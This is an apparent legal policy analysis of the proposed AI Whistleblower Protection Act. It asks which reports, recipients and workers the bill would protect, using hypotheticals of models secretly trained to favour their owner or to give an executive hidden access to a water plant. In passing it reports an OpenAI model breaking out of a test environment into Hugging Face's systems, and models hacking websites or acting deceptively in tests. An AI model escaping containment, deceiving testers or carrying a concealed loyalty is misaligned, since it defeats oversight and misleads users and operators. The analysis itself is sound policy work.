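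The engineer's claim is strong if they can explain that the reviewer never tested the model and that nobody has told the plant. It is weaker if they have only read an announcement that the review found no problem, because their belief that the review was inadequate would then be mostly suspicion.

The engineer's claim is strongest once the plant starts using the model on June 1, because the company's leaders knew about the access, received an objection and supplied the model anyway. The company might say that it logs every use of the access or will remove it in the next version, but the plant's operators still wrongly believe that they control who has access. If the engineer waits this long, however, the city already faces the danger the engineer wanted to prevent.

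The result could be different if the leadership makes a real correction on April 6, for example by scrapping the altered model and disciplining the executive. An engineer who hadn't heard about the correction could still reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond, but one who had heard would find that belief hard to justify. This is so even though a regulator might very much want to know that a senior executive had tried to get secret control of a water plant's defenses. A correction that comes after the report shouldn't matter, because the test is whether the engineer's belief was reasonable when they reported.

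### The proposal to delete the condition

In the analysis that AIWI and CARMA published on July 15, 2026, Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase, which they call "unprecedented in (federal) whistleblowing law". The bill would then protect reports of a substantial and specific danger from AI whether or not the company had responded to it. In April 2025, before the bill appeared, LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, a set of comments from a legal research institute, suggested that California consider copying the federal employees' standard, which has no such condition.

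Gitau and colleagues make three objections. First, the worker would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, which they say no comparable statute requires. Second, nobody knows what counts as an appropriate response, and until years of court decisions settled the question, workers and their lawyers couldn't be sure whether a report was protected. Third, an employer could cite any response, "however cosmetic or insufficient", to argue that the worker has no protection.

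The double burden is lighter because the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. It can still be hard to meet, since workers often know a lot about a danger but very little about what management is doing about it, especially if the company's lawyers are handling the matter confidentially. An engineer who has received an order from leadership is better placed than most, because the order is good evidence of management's attitude.

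The objection about employers is, if anything, understated. Whether the company's response was appropriate helps determine whether the report is protected, so the engineer would have to prove a reasonable belief that the response fell short. If appropriateness were an ordinary defense, the employer would have to prove it instead. The employer's heavier burden of proof applies only to a claim that it would have fired the engineer anyway.

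The condition could affect an ordinary safety report. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues point out that if an employee had spotted the risk beforehand and told the government, current law might not have protected that person. The AI WPA might not have either, because OpenAI could argue that it had not failed to respond if it was already strengthening the test environment or if the employee was the first to notice the weakness.

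Deleting the phrase would help the engineer at the water plant most in the weeks before anyone objects, and again after the superficial review. It would help less with the March 2 report, because a court could still call the danger speculative. Congress would also need to keep the words "may pose", which Gitau and colleagues leave out when they describe the simplified version. The change would not help in the ordinary shopping and politics cases, where the engineer usually can't show a qualifying danger.

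It is unclear how high a priority the change is, even for its supporters. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues, three of the four people who had proposed it, named three significant gaps in the pending bills: silencing agreements, unpaid outside testers and threats to employees' equity. They did not include this condition.

### Is there a case for keeping it?

Neither the bill's sponsors nor lawyers for employers appear to have published a defense of the condition. Senator Chris Coons's office describes the bill as covering "failures to respond to substantial dangers". That description omits the word "appropriately" and doesn't explain why the failure should matter. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, repeats the condition without comment. The firm warns companies to expect complaints about "safeguards deemed insufficient, or other subjective concerns", so it doesn't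 seem to regard the condition as much of a barrier.

Supporters of the bill also tend to say little about the phrase. Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, *The Future of AI Regulation*, first presents the bill as protecting people who report dangers and mentions the failure to respond only later. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes the bill's definitions as very broad. Gitau and colleagues themselves accept that the phrase may have been "a benign drafting choice".

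The best argument for the condition is probably that AI companies deliberately look for dangers in their own models. Suppose testers discover that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen, and the company postpones the release and fixes the problem. Without the condition, a worker could give confidential details of those tests to any member of Congress, and the company couldn't punish the worker for it. The condition limits protection to cases where somebody has mishandled a danger, which also fits the term "AI violation".

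Grassley has described the bill in similar terms, though without mentioning this phrase. In the interview excerpts in his office's *ICYMI Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview* (2025), he says the bill is for people who "see wrongdoing" and is not about "ending companies' rights to confidentiality". The drafters may also have wanted to make clear that neglect counts, so that a worker could report a company for ignoring a danger outsiders created, such as criminals misusing its model.

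The argument about confidentiality has some merit, but the rest of the bill already addresses much of that concern. The bill protects only reports to officials and within the company, so a worker who gave secrets to a rival or a journalist would have no protection. Few people would risk their careers to report a danger that their employer was visibly fixing. A company also has no comparable interest in confidentiality when its leaders have secretly created the danger. If Congress wants to keep the condition for ordinary risks, it could add that deliberately creating or concealing a danger counts as a failure to respond, and that a worker doesn't have to warn the company first.

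## Which agencies could receive the report?

An engineer whose report concerns a listed matter must still take it to a listed recipient. Outside the company, the U.S. Senate bill has three groups:

- "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General"
- "a regulatory or law enforcement agency"
- any member or committee of Congress

Inside the company, the engineer could tell a supervisor or someone with authority to deal with the misconduct. A member of Congress is a safe recipient for a report about any version of the order, but the federal office that specializes in testing AI models may not qualify at all.

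### What the list leaves open

The bill names no lead agency for AI and doesn't define "appropriate". The missing definition has limited effect because the second entry covers any "regulatory or law enforcement agency", whether or not it is appropriate. Read literally, this would fully protect an engineer who took evidence of biased shopping advice to the Federal Aviation Administration. A court might resist that result. But the bill's separate protection for people who assist investigations does refer to an "appropriate" agency, which suggests that the drafters left the word out of the second entry deliberately. An engineer who reports to an agency with some plausible connection to the problem would probably not lose protection because of that choice.

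A mistake about what kind of body the recipient is could be more serious. The reasonable-belief rule covers the engineer's beliefs about the conduct and, for internal reports, about the recipient's authority, but the bill has no similar wording for outside recipients. An engineer who reasonably mistook an advisory office for a regulator might therefore lose protection.

The AI WPA would not require any recipient to investigate. Federal employees have a stronger system, in which an independent office reviews their disclosures and, if it finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, the head of the agency concerned must investigate and report back. Under the AI WPA, an agency could leave the engineer's email unread. The engineer would still be protected, but the hidden loyalty would stay in the model. It therefore makes sense to choose a recipient that can act on the report, as well as one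 that the law covers.

The disclosure must also be a "lawful act", but the engineer's best evidence will often be a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who give trade secrets to a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. That should cover an engineer who reports fraud, but it is less help to one who reports a danger without alleging that anyone broke the law. If the customer is a military contractor, the evidence may include classified information, which has to go through approved channels.

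### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC is the natural recipient in the shopping case because it enforces the federal ban on deceptive practices. It also clearly qualifies, since it both writes rules and brings cases. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, describes the agency as "a cop on the beat for our markets". The FTC's powers are civil, but the bill doesn't limit "law enforcement" to criminal law.

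The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and it can seek orders to stop a deceptive practice. In some privacy cases, it has made companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. A similar order could require the company to withdraw or retrain the biased assistant.

Getting money back for shoppers would be harder. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FTC used one section of its founding law to obtain refunds for more than 40 years, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the section didn't allow them. The agency can still seek refunds when a company breaks certain rules, so the engineer has a practical reason to mention the Consumer Review Rule as well as the general ban on deception.

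The FTC would probably be interested in a report from inside an AI company. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation it had started that summer. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands run to more than 50 pages each and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that people at other AI companies had received such demands too.

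The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. None of this reporting suggests that the FTC is looking for secret favoritism toward a model's owner. But its demand for marketing materials is relevant, because a false promise of neutrality would appear there. Curi also reports that Anthropic warned investors the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs models, so the company evidently takes the FTC's powers seriously.

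The AI WPA would protect employees who testify or assist in an agency's investigation related to a listed matter, even if they never planned to become whistleblowers. If the FTC questioned an engineer about how staff had trained a shopping assistant, the company couldn't punish the engineer for answering truthfully.

An engineer might still hesitate to rely on the FTC alone. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. If the company's owner is a political ally or opponent of the president, the engineer may doubt that the agency will handle the report impartially. The engineer could guard against this with little effort by also sending the report to a member of Congress from the other party.

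### A bill for people who report to the FTC

Representatives Jan Schakowsky (D-IL), Lori Trahan (D-MA) and Tom Kean Jr. (R-NJ) introduced the FTC Whistleblower Act on October 9, 2026. According to Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees who disclose violations of consumer protection and antitrust laws to the FTC, and create incentives for them to come forward. Trahan said that workers who bring the FTC information "take the risk alone", and the agency currently has no comprehensive program to protect and reward whistleblowers.

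This bill has clear advantages for an engineer in the shopping case. As the sponsors describe it, the engineer would need to connect the order to consumer protection law but wouldn't have to deal with the AI WPA's definitions of artificial intelligence. The incentives also address a loss the AI WPA leaves out, since even a worker who wins a retaliation case may never again earn what an AI company paid.

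The bill would help less in the other cases. In the politics case, it would help only if the company had deceived its customers. The sponsors describe protection for reports to the FTC, but in the government and concealed-control cases, the most useful recipients are usually other agencies.

The bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress because its sponsors introduced it less than three months before the session ends. Schakowsky and Trahan introduced an earlier version in November 2024, also too late to get far (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). Only those two Democrats sponsored that version, so Kean's support for the new bill is progress.

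### The Justice Department and the FBI

The Justice Department and the FBI are the easiest recipients to justify under the bill. It names the Attorney General, and the FBI clearly qualifies as a law enforcement agency. The department can prosecute wire fraud, false statements to the government and hacking, and it can bring civil claims against contractors that defraud the government.

The FBI's most useful power in these cases may be the search warrant. A company that learns of an investigation could retrain its model, delete the training data and deny that the model ever had a hidden loyalty. With enough evidence of a crime, the FBI could get a warrant to seize the records and a copy of the model first. The engineer could make this much easier by identifying the model version, the training run and the people who approved it.

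The FBI is a particularly good choice in the concealed-control case. It investigates both hacking and foreign espionage, so it could look into the executive's secret access without settling who would benefit. It could also warn the customer before anyone used the access. Prosecutors might be less interested in the shopping case, because they would have to prove fraud beyond a reasonable doubt, while the FTC could more easily seek a civil order. If the company had also misled its investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission would be another suitable recipient.

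The bill doesn't require the recipient to have authority over the matter reported. If the engineer reported a danger to the FBI and agents concluded that nobody had committed a crime, the report would still have gone to a law enforcement agency.

### Inspectors general and the agency that bought the model

In the government case, the official who bought the model would want to know about the bias and could stop using the model immediately. But a report to that official might not be protected, because buying software isn't regulation, and a purchasing officer at, say, the Department of Veterans Affairs is not obviously a "regulatory official". The engineer could argue that the department as a whole is a regulatory agency because it issues regulations, but it would be safer not to depend on that argument.

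The agency's inspector general is a better choice. Inspectors general investigate fraud, waste and misconduct in their agencies' programs. They can subpoena documents from contractors, and many of their investigators can carry weapons and make arrests. An inspector general's office therefore has a strong claim to be a law enforcement agency, even though its parent agency has another purpose.

An inspector general who finds reasonable grounds to suspect a federal crime must promptly report it to the Attorney General. An inspector general can also recommend that the government stop doing business with the company, but can't prosecute the company or cancel its contract. Inspectors general have limited independence, as President Trump showed by dismissing about 17 of them in January 2025.

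The engineer may already have some protection for this kind of report under a law for employees of federal contractors, which Gitau and colleagues cite as a precedent for covering outside testers. That law also covers reports of gross waste of federal money, which the AI WPA omits. It names inspectors general and officials who oversee the contract as recipients, and the AI WPA would be clearer if it did the same.

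### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) clearly counts as a regulatory agency because it writes campaign finance rules and enforces them with civil penalties. In the politics case, it would be a suitable recipient only if a campaign had asked the company to slant its chatbot.

Even with good evidence, an engineer might get little help from the FEC. The commission has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation. When departures leave it with fewer than four members, as happened in 2025, it can receive complaints but can't decide them.

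A formal complaint would also identify the engineer to the company, because the person who makes it must sign and swear to it, and the commission sends the accused a copy within five days of receiving it. The AI WPA would forbid the company to retaliate, but an engineer who doesn't want to be identified right away might do better with the Justice Department, which can prosecute deliberate and serious violations of the same laws.

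### The cybersecurity agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would be an obvious place to report a model that secretly lets an executive into a power plant's network. It is less clear whether CISA qualifies to receive the report, because it mostly advises companies, shares warnings and helps after attacks, and is not a police force.

But CISA does have some regulatory power. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, a power its parent department used in 2017 to make them remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. A 2022 law also told CISA to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, and let it subpoena information from those that don't. An engineer would therefore have a good argument that CISA is a regulatory agency, though their employer could answer that CISA doesn't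 regulate AI developers.

CISA's role in AI security is also growing. According to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), a June 2026 presidential order gave CISA and the Treasury new tasks, including a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The Congressional Research Service also lists binding directives for civilian federal systems among the tasks under the order.

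If CISA believed the engineer, it could tell federal agencies to disconnect the model and could warn private customers about it. It generally couldn't punish the developer or force a private company to stop using the model. The FBI can investigate the executive but has no similar power over other agencies' computer systems, so the engineer has good reason to tell both.

### The federal AI testing center

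The most doubtful recipient is the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center assesses new AI models, so its staff might understand at once why a particular set of training examples was suspicious.

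But the center doesn't regulate anyone. It can't order a company to hand over or withdraw a model, and its access to models has depended on voluntary agreements. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls "nonregulatory". Under the ordinary meaning of the bill's words, a report to the center alone probably wouldn't count.

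The engineer's best reply would be that the report went to the Commerce Department, which does regulate. In June 2026 the department used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5. A court might accept that a branch of a regulatory department is part of a regulatory agency, or it might treat the center as a separate agency and consider only what the center does. An engineer who wants to tell the department would do better to write to the Secretary of Commerce or the bureau that runs export controls.

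Recent changes make this argument harder to make. ABC News, citing two former officials, reports that the administration recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had described a plan to move three senior officials there, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. As the center's staff move closer to White House advisers, a report to the center looks less like a report to a regulatory department.

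The center may also struggle to act on a report. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress its findings, while others think the connection could bring the center more influence and money. Either could happen, but an engineer deciding whom to tell would have to assume that the center might not act on a report or pass it on.

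Congress could remove the doubt about the center's status. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced Jay Obernolte's bill to put the center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A legal basis alone wouldn't make the center a regulator, but a broader discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, probably would. Bullock explains that the draft would move the center out of NIST, authorize $100 million a year for it, and let it write rules for auditing AI companies and penalize companies that refuse to cooperate. Adding the center to the AI WPA's list by name would be simpler.

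### Why Congress is the safest choice

The bill protects reports to "any Member of Congress". The member doesn't have to sit on a technology committee, represent the engineer's state, or be able to do anything about the problem. Reporting to a member also avoids any dispute about what counts as a regulatory agency.

Congress is most useful in the politics case, where perhaps no agency has clear authority over the company. It can also look into conduct that current law doesn't forbid, because it can change the law. But the bill would protect a report to Congress only if the report concerned a matter the bill lists.

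A member of Congress can write to the company, question the FTC's chairman at a hearing, or ask an agency why it hasn't acted. This pressure can matter when an agency has ignored a report. Members can't fine a company or order it to retrain a model. Committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, but an individual member usually can't.

The engineer would also give up control of the information. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits and prosecution over what they reveal in debate, so a member could read the engineer's documents aloud in the chamber. A member could also tell the company about the report. Before sending anything sensitive, the engineer would want to find out how the member's office handles whistleblowers. In the politics case, the engineer would also want to avoid a member whom the chatbot has been trained to favor.

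### Do state attorneys general count?

In the shopping case, a state attorney general might achieve more than the FTC, because state consumer protection laws often allow officials to recover money for buyers. State attorneys general are also already interested in AI companies. According to Curi's article on the FTC's demands for documents, a group of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had misled users about its chatbot's safety.

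Whether a state attorney general's office qualifies may depend on the AI WPA's omission of the word "Federal". The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports to "a Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency", and the AI WPA uses the same phrase without "Federal". A 2021 law on money laundering, which the AI WPA's list follows even more closely, also includes the word. Courts often assume that a change to borrowed wording is deliberate. A state attorney general's office is also a law enforcement agency in the ordinary sense.

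The company would reply that the drafters of the AI WPA left out the word "federal" by mistake, since the whole bill concerns federal matters. An "AI violation" must involve a breach of federal law or a danger, and the other outside recipients are all federal. The company would add that Congress can name states when it wants to protect reports to them, as it did in a 2008 consumer product safety law that lists "the attorney general of a State".

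Gitau and colleagues propose naming state officials expressly, alongside their call to cover breaches of state AI law, so the proposal doesn't necessarily mean they think the present text excludes those officials. But it does suggest they wouldn't want a whistleblower to rely on the present text to cover reports to state officials.

The engineer has the better argument from the text, but relying on that argument would be rash when the engineer could also send the report to the FTC or a senator. A report to a state official would also have to allege more than a breach of state law.

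### Reporting inside the company

The bill doesn't require an internal report first, so the engineer could go to an agency on the day the order arrives. If the order breaks federal law, warning the company first doesn't strengthen the engineer's claim and gives executives time to destroy evidence. If the engineer reports a danger rather than a violation, an internal objection may be worth that risk because it helps show that the company failed to respond.

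A report to a supervisor always counts, even if that supervisor passed on the order. The engineer could also tell anyone else "working for the employer" who they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. This would usually include the company's lawyers and compliance staff. A safety team would qualify if the engineer had good reason to think it could investigate. The AI WPA is more generous here than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers similar people but does not expressly allow for a mistake about their authority.

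Whether the bill covers reports to the board is less certain. If the chief executive gave the order, the board may be the only body inside the company that can overrule it. Independent directors oversee the company but aren't its employees, so the company could argue that they don't "work for" it. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would exclude the people best able to stop the chief executive. Naming directors in the bill would settle the matter.

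Telling a colleague who has no authority to act on the report wouldn't count. The engineer also wouldn't be safe posting the order in a chat channel that hundreds of employees read. Some readers might have authority to act, but the company could say it punished the engineer for spreading confidential information to everyone else. A direct message to one responsible person would be much easier to defend.

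### Customers, the press and the public

The bill doesn't protect a warning to the customer, which is a strange gap in the concealed-control case. If the model guards a private power plant, the plant's operators could disconnect the model within hours. But they are neither a government agency nor the engineer's employer, so an engineer who called them directly could lose protection, even though that call may be the most useful response. It would be safer for the engineer to tell the FBI or CISA and ask them to warn the plant, but that takes time and depends on someone there taking the report seriously.

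Journalists and the public aren't on the list of recipients either, and courts are unlikely to extend protection to reports made to them. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a newspaper argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected them. A federal appeals court rejected the argument because the Act doesn't list the press as a recipient. That court covers California, where many leading AI companies have their headquarters.

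In 2021 Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower whose story the FTC bill's sponsors cite, gave internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*. If an AI engineer did the same, the AI WPA could protect the disclosures to the SEC and Congress, but not the one to the newspaper.

Gitau and colleagues want to protect public disclosure in some circumstances, and they describe letting employees go directly to the public as unprecedented in the United States. That claim is too strong for federal employees, since Teresa Chambers won protection for remarks to a newspaper. It is more accurate for employees of private companies, where federal whistleblower laws usually list who can receive a report.

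A good argument for allowing public disclosure here is that users who know a chatbot favors its owner can discount its answers, whether or not an agency has power to act. But a false public accusation is hard to take back. Some users thought Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions because it had been instructed to, but no one has shown that it was. An investigator with a subpoena could check the training records before accusing anybody, which a journalist usually couldn't do.

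The proposal would protect workers who went public if they had reported "through internal or external channels" without getting adequate action in a reasonable time. It would also protect them if there was an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health, or if they reasonably believed that using those channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. It would not protect the disclosure of classified information.

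These conditions would be easier to meet than may be intended when the company's own leaders gave the order. The proposal is meant to keep official channels as the default, but an internal complaint will often be futile in that case, and the word "or" could let the engineer go to the press without trying the FTC or Congress. Requiring the engineer to try an official recipient outside the company first, except in an emergency or where that too would be futile, would fit the proposal's aim better.

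## Who is protected, and does protection reach someone who refuses the order?

The AI WPA would protect an engineer who reports the order to a listed recipient, but not one who only refuses to carry it out. An engineer who wants to refuse could get some protection by telling a supervisor why the order is illegal or dangerous. The bill also covers contractors. It would protect outside evaluators against their own employers, but probably not against the company whose model they test.

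### An engineer who reports the order

The U.S. Senate bill protects a "covered individual", which includes current and former employees and independent contractors. An "employer" is any person or organization in commerce that pays a covered individual for work. An engineer on the developer's payroll is clearly covered.

Neither definition is limited to AI companies. If a power plant technician discovered that the plant's security model secretly obeyed an outsider, the plant couldn't fire the technician for telling the FBI. Fisher Phillips suggests that industry groups may want to comment on the bill's breadth, since it could cover every employer that uses AI tools.

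The report must be a "lawful act", which limits how the engineer can collect evidence. Describing the order from memory would normally be lawful, but breaking into an executive's email to find a copy would not. Trade secret law also restricts which files the engineer may take.

Some engineers report problems as part of their job. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, warn that employers may deny protection to this "duty speech" by arguing that a safety researcher was merely doing their job, and recommend protecting it explicitly. The AI WPA doesn't explicitly protect duty speech, but nothing in its text excludes reports that workers had a duty to make.

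The executive who gave the order may face no personal liability for firing the engineer. The definition of "employer" covers officers only if they pay the worker, and normally the company does that. The engineer could still bring a claim against the company. Gitau and colleagues want to add fines of up to $10,000 for individuals, and prison sentences for those who knowingly retaliate.

### An engineer who only refuses

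The bill protects people who give information or take part in official investigations, but it doesn't mention refusing to train a model. If an engineer declines the assignment without explanation and the company fires them for it, the bill offers no remedy.

The closest case is the Fifth Circuit's *Getman v. Administrative Review Board* (2008), which interpreted similar wording in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Margot Getman, a stock analyst, planned to give a company a lukewarm rating. When a review committee questioned her, she said it could change the rating but she wouldn't sign the report. Her firm later fired her. She argued that her only choices were to break the law or refuse. The court ruled against her because she had never told anyone that she thought a higher rating would be illegal. The decision isn't binding precedent, but it upheld the view of the Labor Department's review board,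 which would probably hear cases under the AI WPA too.

An engineer who received a leadership order would have a somewhat better case than Getman, because nobody had told Getman to change the rating. But the engineer would still need to state the concern. "I won't work on this" might mean only that the engineer is busy or thinks the project is a bad idea. If the engineer instead writes to a supervisor, "I won't train the assistant to favor our vacuum cleaners, because we tell customers it's neutral and I think that's illegal," that is an internal disclosure, because it gives the supervisor information about a suspected violation of federal law.

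Even then, the company could say it fired the engineer for refusing to work, not for explaining why. It would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired someone who refused without giving a reason. That would be hard to produce if other engineers had turned down projects without consequences, but much easier if the company had always fired people who refused. An engineer could avoid this problem by objecting and then carrying out the order, but would then have helped build the hidden loyalty.

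Gitau and colleagues propose protecting workers who refuse an order that they reasonably believe would require them to violate federal law, or state law on AI. Federal employees already have similar protection. This would be an improvement, but the wording has two weaknesses. The wording covers only orders that would require "the covered individual" to break the law, and a company could argue that an engineer who adjusts a model's training breaks no law because the marketing department makes the false claim to customers. It also leaves out dangerous but legal orders, even though the bill protects reports about them. Protecting anyone who refuses to take part in what they reasonably believe is an AI violation would solve the first problem and most of the second.

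### Someone who took part, or who helped a colleague

The bill does not address whether an engineer who trained the model before reporting it loses protection. Its "lawful act" requirement applies to the report rather than to the engineer's earlier work, so the better reading is that the engineer can still be protected.

The AI WPA takes its complaint procedure from the aviation whistleblower law, which doesn't protect workers who deliberately cause a safety violation "without direction" from their employer. The AI WPA doesn't borrow that exclusion. Even if a court applied it by analogy, it wouldn't cover an engineer who followed a leadership order, because that engineer acted under direction.

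The company might claim it fired the engineer for helping create the hidden loyalty, but few juries would believe that if it kept everyone else who worked on the project. The bill gives no immunity from prosecution or from lawsuits by customers, however, so an engineer who knowingly helped deceive people should talk to a lawyer before talking to the FBI. Ganz and Koch recommend legal immunity for protected disclosures, but this would cover only the engineer's report, not their part in training the model.

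Colleagues who help the engineer have less protection. The AI WPA protects people who assist official investigations, but this doesn't clearly cover a colleague who explains the training logs to the engineer before the report or testifies in the engineer's lawsuit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects workers who "cause information to be provided", but the bill leaves those words out.

There is a similar gap before a report is sent. Suppose the company finds the engineer's unsent letter to a senator and fires the engineer. The aviation law protects a worker who "is about to provide" information, if the employer has any knowledge of it. The AI WPA has no such wording, so the engineer would have to argue that writing the letter was already part of providing the information.

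Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone covered by the bill who lawfully helps another covered person make a disclosure or pursue a complaint. This could matter for reporting a hidden loyalty, because one employee may have seen the order while another understands what the training data does, and neither could write a convincing report alone.

### A former contractor who prepared training data

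Suppose the company pays a freelancer to write sample conversations in which an assistant recommends the owner's vacuum cleaners. Months after the contract ends, the freelancer sees the assistant advertised as neutral and tells the FTC about the conversations. The bill covers former independent contractors, so the freelancer qualifies. The advertisement helps make the freelancer's belief reasonable, because without it the freelancer might have assumed that the company would tell customers about the preference.

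The company could refuse to hire a former freelancer again or warn other companies not to hire them. The bill's wording is less clear here, because it forbids discrimination against employees in the terms of "employment or post-employment" but for contractors mentions only the terms of their work. A court would probably reject the argument that a company may do what it likes once the contract is over, since the bill names former contractors and that reading would give them almost nothing. The ban on blacklisting also makes most sense for people who are looking for their next job.

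If the freelancer had worked through a staffing firm, the developer would have paid the firm and not the worker. The freelancer would then be in much the same position as an outside evaluator.

### An outside evaluator

AI companies often let independent organizations test their models before release. Suppose an evaluator at one of these organizations finds signs that a model secretly obeys an executive at the developer and reports them to the FBI.

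Gitau and colleagues argue that this evaluator isn't a "covered individual" in relation to the developer. The evaluator works for the testing organization, which may have an unpaid partnership with the developer. Their reading is plausible, but the evaluator would still have some protection. The testing organization is also an employer, and the bill doesn't require the reported misconduct to be the employer's own. The organization therefore couldn't fire the evaluator for going to the FBI, even if it feared losing the developer's cooperation. Employees of a public company's contractors had to wait until 2014 for the Supreme Court to confirm, by six votes to three, that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected them, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC*.

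The bill is less certain to stop the developer itself from retaliating, for example by pressing the organization to fire the evaluator. It forbids an "employer" to discriminate "directly or indirectly" against "a covered individual", and doesn't expressly require that the individual work for that employer. Since the developer has paid staff and the evaluator is somebody's employee, a literal reading would forbid the developer's pressure. But the bill defines "employer" in terms of paying people for work, and remedies such as reinstatement make little sense against a company that never employed the evaluator, so a court could easily decide that the bill covers only retaliation by the individual's own employer.

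The developer could also punish the whole organization by refusing to let it test any more models. The bill protects only individuals, so the organization would have no claim. Its managers might then discourage staff from reporting, although they couldn't legally punish those who did.

The bill protects an evaluator's internal report only if it goes to someone at the evaluator's own employer. It wouldn't protect an email to the developer's safety team, even though that may be the most natural thing to do.

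Unpaid testers have the weakest position. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the bills cover only people a company pays, and that companies can suspend the accounts of outside researchers who find something inconvenient. A tester who received free computing credits might argue that these count as "any compensation", but that argument would be hard to win if the credits were only for running the tests.

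Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to any person or organization that an employer has given access to a nonpublic AI system or safety information under a written agreement. They would also widen the definition of "employer" to include anyone who can influence that person's work through a written contract, and allow a lawsuit without a complaint to the Secretary of Labor where that process doesn't fit. These changes would solve most of the evaluator's problems but would do less for an independent researcher who discovered a hidden loyalty in a public chatbot.

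### Complaining to the Secretary of Labor

A worker who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under the U.S. Code's procedure for aviation whistleblowers. The Labor Department notifies the company and makes an initial check. It dismisses the complaint unless the worker offers some evidence that the protected report was a "contributing factor" in the retaliation. It also stops if the company can prove at this stage that it would have done the same thing without the report.

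If the complaint passes this check, the department has 60 days to investigate and decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe it. If it finds reasonable cause, it issues a preliminary order that can reinstate the worker. Each side then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing, but an objection doesn't suspend reinstatement. The department is supposed to issue its final order within 120 days of the end of the hearing, and the losing side can take the case to a federal appeals court.

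Gitau and colleagues want to add injunctions so that workers can keep their jobs during a dispute. Preliminary reinstatement already does part of this, but courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce reinstatement orders that are not yet final, so a clear power to issue injunctions would still help.

### What the worker has to prove

Courts have recently disagreed about how large a role a "contributing factor" must play. Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS, told a supervisor that traders were improperly pressing him to support their business in his research. UBS fired him about a month after his second complaint, and a jury awarded him $903,300. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that whistleblowers don't have to prove retaliatory intent under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which uses the same burdens of proof as the aviation law.

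Murray then lost his verdict for a different reason. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit found this too broad because the report must actually help cause the firing. For example, if a company fires a whistleblower for unrelated reasons but consults a lawyer first because of the report, the report has affected how the firing happened without contributing to it. One of the three judges dissented.

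In November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). The Second Circuit covers New York. Courts elsewhere, including the one that covers California, have used the looser wording in similar cases, so an engineer in San Francisco may have a slightly easier case to prove than one in Manhattan. Being fired soon after reporting would be useful evidence under either test. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation if the company acted within 90 days of the report, unless it could prove otherwise.

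### Going to court

A worker can go to court after 180 days, but the department would probably often take longer than that to decide. The periods for investigating, objecting and writing a final order can total 210 days, not counting the hearing itself. A worker who caused the delay in bad faith would have to keep waiting.

The bill applies the aviation law's burdens of proof to complaints before the Secretary but, unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, doesn't mention them for lawsuits. A company could argue that a worker who sues must meet a stricter test and prove that the report was the decisive reason for the firing. A judge would probably apply the same burdens at both stages, since it would be odd for a worker's case to become harder only because the department was slow. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the bill.

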